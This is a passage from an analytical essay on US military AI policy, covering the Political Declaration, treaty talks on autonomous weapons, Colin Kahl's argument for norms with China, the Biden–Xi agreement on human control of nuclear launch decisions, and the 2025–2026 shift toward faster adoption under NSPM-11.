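Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association traced the motive for the Declaration to the CCW talks, where a significant number of states had supported a binding ban. If she is right, the United States wanted to offer an alternative to governments that felt they had to act. The danger for treaty supporters is that a government will endorse the Declaration, tell its public it has acted, and lose interest in the Geneva talks.

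American officials can reply that states can agree on a non-binding text sooner than a treaty. The Declaration gained 46 endorsing states within nine months of its launch, while CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. But the Declaration moved faster mostly because the United States could go ahead without Russia or China, whereas the CCW needs every member's agreement. Its Dutch chair found consensus difficult even on non-binding elements. A group of willing states could also write a treaty outside the CCW, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute has urged governments to look beyond that forum. Such a treaty might come quickly, though probably without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

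The reply about scope has better support. The Declaration covers software that recommends targets to a commander, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover because a person still decides whether to attack. Armed forces already use such software in Ukraine and the Middle East. This is a good reason for general rules on military AI, but it does not make a treaty on autonomous weapons unnecessary.

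Steene and Jenks point to the Declaration's promise that endorsing states will promote it "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere. Austria agreed to lead the Declaration's oversight group and was one of the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026. Belgium and Ireland, which have also endorsed the Declaration, joined the proposal. Türkiye, another endorsing state, prefers guidelines, like the United States. Endorsement has not stopped governments from pressing for a treaty or brought the United States closer to accepting one.

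## Kahl's case for international norms, and the change in American policy since 2025

While American diplomats were negotiating the Declaration's wording, the Pentagon was also trying to interest China in norms for military AI. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks made the case in mid-June 2023, a month before Kahl left office, in the opinion article *What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence*. She did not mention the Declaration, but cited the 2012 directive, the ethical principles and the January 2023 revision as evidence that the department had worked on responsible use for more than a decade. She wrote that the challenge now was to convince other countries, including China, to commit to norms as well.

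Her one specific request concerned nuclear weapons. She wrote that if China "credibly and verifiably" matched the American commitment to human involvement in decisions to use them, its neighbours might warmly welcome the move. She did not explain how China could prove it was keeping such a promise.

Analysts writing for CNAS (2023) doubted that Beijing would accept the offer. Bill Drexel pointed out that China had recently avoided other arrangements for managing crises. Michael Depp also expected little from China, but thought Hicks was mainly reassuring countries that already worked with the United States. They were too pessimistic about the nuclear request, which China accepted in a narrower form 17 months later.

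### Kahl's argument

Kahl has set out his views in a 2023 exit interview, Just Security's *An Insider View of the Defense Department with Colin Kahl*; a January 2025 webinar, Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*; and the Carnegie podcast ten months later. He does not mention the Declaration in any of them. He argues for international norms and talks in general terms, nearly always with China in mind, so his case supports the Declaration only indirectly.

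Kahl told Just Security that the United States and China should both want guardrails because AI will shape people's lives in ways that neither country can control. This argument is convincing for some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, because it would hardly matter to the victims which country had built the model.

The argument from shared interest is weaker for ordinary military AI, where most of the harm falls on the enemy. An army with effective targeting software has a selfish reason to restrain it only if the software's errors could harm the army itself or widen the war. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler give two examples of such errors in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026): an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or an autonomous drone ship collides with another country's. Shared interest is a good reason to adopt tests and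 safeguards against these accidents, but it gives countries little reason to limit weapons that work as intended.

Kahl also said in the 2023 interview that democracies did not want a world in which China set the rules for new technologies. He presented norms both as protection for everyone and as a way to gain an advantage over China, a combination that a Chinese official could reasonably distrust.

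Kahl argues that rivals can compete and cooperate at the same time. In his account, the first Trump administration had mostly given up on cooperating with China, while the Obama administration, in which he also served, had competed too little. The Biden administration tried to do both. It refused to make concessions on Taiwan or human rights in return for Chinese help with problems that China had its own reasons to solve. In the 2025 podcast, he added that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated during the Cold War on eradicating smallpox and on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

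Beijing did not accept these terms. Kahl said Chinese officials treated talks as a favour to the United States and wanted something in return. By his account, they would discuss AI and strategic stability if Washington lifted its export controls, or AI and nuclear security if it pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Kahl thought they knew Washington would refuse, but he offered this as an impression and named others, including Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as the people who had been in the room. Qian Xiao of Tsinghua University told the Brookings audience that new sanctions had made even unofficial talks harder.

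Kahl said in 2023 that the Biden administration was "testing the hypothesis" that it would negotiate more effectively with Beijing if other advanced democracies supported it. The Declaration is a fair test of that hypothesis, although Kahl did not present it as one. Most of America's main allies endorsed the Declaration, but China did not. China's one concession on military AI came from a meeting between Xi and Biden, and Kahl understood that Xi made it partly as a favour to Biden, who was about to leave office.

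Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings talks with Chinese experts, expected norms to spread in the other direction. He said nuclear non-proliferation norms had emerged between the two superpowers before reaching the rest of the world, and he hoped AI norms would do the same. Events so far fit his account better than the idea of leverage through allies, though a single agreement is weak evidence for either.

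### Why Kahl prefers talks to a slowdown

When Chivvis suggested that the two countries might slow down together, as in arms control, Kahl replied that a slowdown in AI would be harder to verify. Governments can count bombers on a runway or missiles in a field, but they cannot easily monitor a technology "that will be laced into everything". He also doubted that either side would want to slow down, since both connect AI with their prosperity and security.

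He would instead talk to China about a few foreseeable catastrophes. In the podcast he named cyberattacks that could shut down hospitals or power grids, engineered pathogens, and advanced AI that pursues its own goals. He said the two governments might disagree about the values an AI system should have, but both want humans to control it, and he described the Chinese Communist Party as "obsessed with control".

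Kahl's verification argument is sound for military software but may be too pessimistic about hardware. He estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power is in the United States or run by American companies, and about 15 per cent is Chinese. Chips and data centres are physical, so outsiders can at least estimate how many there are. A limit on the largest training projects might therefore be easier to check than a limit on what an army does with a finished model.

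The difficulty of verifying military uses of AI affects norms as much as treaties. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said at the Brookings webinar that governments had spent years writing rules for responsible conduct in cyberspace, then accused one another of breaking them because nobody could verify who had. An unverifiable norm is most likely to last where each government has its own reasons to comply. The few catastrophic risks Kahl identifies meet that condition fairly well.

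However, they mostly involve terrorists, hackers and AI that nobody controls, so they have little in common with the Declaration's measures on testing and training. The closest overlap was a measure on nuclear weapons, which the drafters removed in 2023.

Kahl sees norms as a way to manage a competition that he expects to continue, and he does not want the United States to hold back its own military AI. He fears a war over Taiwan as much as the other catastrophes, and he backs Pentagon plans to use large numbers of drones, some of them autonomous, to make a Chinese landing impossible. He thinks that drones and AI decision tools have overwhelmingly favoured the defender in Ukraine, though he conceded that people could argue the opposite.

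### What Biden and Xi agreed

Kahl's main evidence that talks can produce results is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents met in Lima, Peru, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Kahl named the right city at the Brookings webinar in January but later, in the 2025 podcast, placed the meeting at the G20.

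Kahl called it a "meaningful outcome" but was not yet convinced that China took the question seriously. "It took years to get China to do that," he said. Stokes and Remler described the effort as a year of "grinding diplomacy".

The Lima agreement is also narrower than Hicks's request. She had wanted human involvement in all actions critical to *informing* and executing a nuclear decision, but the agreement covers only the decision itself. A government could honour it and still let AI sort the satellite data its leader uses to judge whether missiles are on their way. If the software is wrong and the leader has ten minutes to decide, human control over the launch order may not help much.

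Nuclear-armed states have not settled what human control means either. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found "limited clarity" about national positions and about terms such as "human-in-the-loop". Attendees at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements on human control. The United States, Britain and France made their promise in 2022 and China made its own in 2024, which leaves Russia as the exception. The attendees knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to give AI a larger role in nuclear command.

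Kahl has worked on this problem since leaving government. With Stokes and two other researchers, he wrote CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which lists three things that determine how dangerous a use of AI is: the role of humans, whether AI favours attack or defence, and whether the system could become a single point of failure, so that one error brings down everything that depends on it. The report recommends norms for AI in nuclear arsenals, along with policy and technical criteria for "exactly how and when" to keep humans in the loop. Such criteria would begin to fill the gap in the Lima wording.

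The report also discusses AI in conventional forces, which a rule about launch decisions does not cover. An autonomous weapon might attack a radar or command post that the enemy needs for its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that such an attack could prompt nuclear retaliation. AI could therefore help start a nuclear war even if humans made every nuclear decision.

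Kahl is also a member of a committee on AI and nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dr. Colin Kahl*.

### The unofficial talks with China

Kahl has also helped run a Track II dialogue, a series of talks between non-officials. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began it in October 2019 with money from Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation. By January 2025, the two teams had held 11 rounds and planned another for February, and Kahl had led the American delegation for a couple of years.

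According to Meserole, one early exercise had each side write memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. The purpose was to address one cause of arms races. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts will deploy the technology without understanding its faults, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and the memos made that belief harder to hold.

Later rounds used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an accident threatened to escalate, without saying which country had caused it. When the participants met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. In August 2024 the two sides published a shared glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on it, said the group had discussed "meaningful human control" to find out why the two sides understood the phrase differently, rather than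 just to agree on a compromise definition.

Kahl told the webinar that the teams had agreed, among other things, on human control of nuclear launches, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary. Neither showed that the dialogue had influenced Biden or Xi. The United States had already committed itself to human control in 2022, and Hicks had publicly asked China to do the same. The talks may have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts could accept the idea.

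The United States had published its policies on military AI, but according to Schneider, the American participants were still waiting for comparable public statements from China after 11 rounds of unofficial talks. Kahl considered these talks worthwhile but wanted official ones as well. In November 2025 he said he had seen "zero appetite" for official talks in the Trump administration.

China had raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea the previous month. According to CNAS, the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had taken place by the time Stokes and Remler published their article in May 2026.

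### American policy since January 2025

Kahl approved of the new administration's faster adoption of AI in the military and intelligence agencies, and gave its work on innovation a B+. But he regretted that this was happening while officials were showing "deep skepticism about the laws of war and ethical frameworks", and he called moving fast without legal and ethical guardrails "especially reckless". He also worried about the loss of military lawyers, inspectors general and young technical staff.

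Kahl served in two Democratic administrations and admitted in 2023 that he was not objective about Trump. But he already wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster, and complained in the same interview that promising technologies could "wither on the vine" while it waited two years for a budget. He broadly agrees with the Trump administration about pace but disagrees about the safeguards that should come with it.

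The administration at first paid little attention to military norms. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan focused on the private sector and "largely sidestepped" the subject, according to Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025).

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to speed up its use of AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute.

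Trump followed on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. The White House said the old document had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from governance first to adoption first.

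The administration has a reasonable case. A two-year review is of little use for a commercial model that its maker will replace within months, and even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal". NSPM-11 still provides for safety on paper, since one of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable and comply with law and policy.

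Critics doubt that anyone will carry out that part. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Kane and Chaudhry object, more practically, that the memorandum provides no money for assurance and makes no office responsible for it.

The staffing figures support them. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

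That same month, American forces were preparing to rely on AI more heavily than ever, judging by the opening of the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

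The Declaration calls for a military AI system's use to be defined and tested, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that officers will defer to fluent recommendations that come with precise coordinates. The 30-day rule leaves the United States very little time to keep its commitments, though it does not prove that the country is breaking them.

### Whether the Declaration and the directive still stand

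American support for international statements on military AI has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, backed a "blueprint for action". Eighty-five states attended the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. By late that month, 40 of them had endorsed its outcome document, but the United States and China had not.

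The United States does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration. In May 2026, Stokes and Remler still described it as a framework that 54 other countries "now support", and suggested that Trump and Xi could "refresh" its principles. But the administration does not appear to have reaffirmed it or convened the second conference that members had planned for 2025.

Directive 3000.09 is under more direct pressure. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NSPM-11 then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use.

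Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops, allies and partners if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is more favourable. It welcomes the decision to put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, but argues that the update will matter only if it also modernises the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

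The 90 days ended around 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, and Kahl does not appear to have commented publicly on the order to rewrite the directive his office drafted. If the revision weakened the rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment", it would not contradict the measures the United States asked other countries to endorse, because American diplomats had already agreed to remove that phrase from them.
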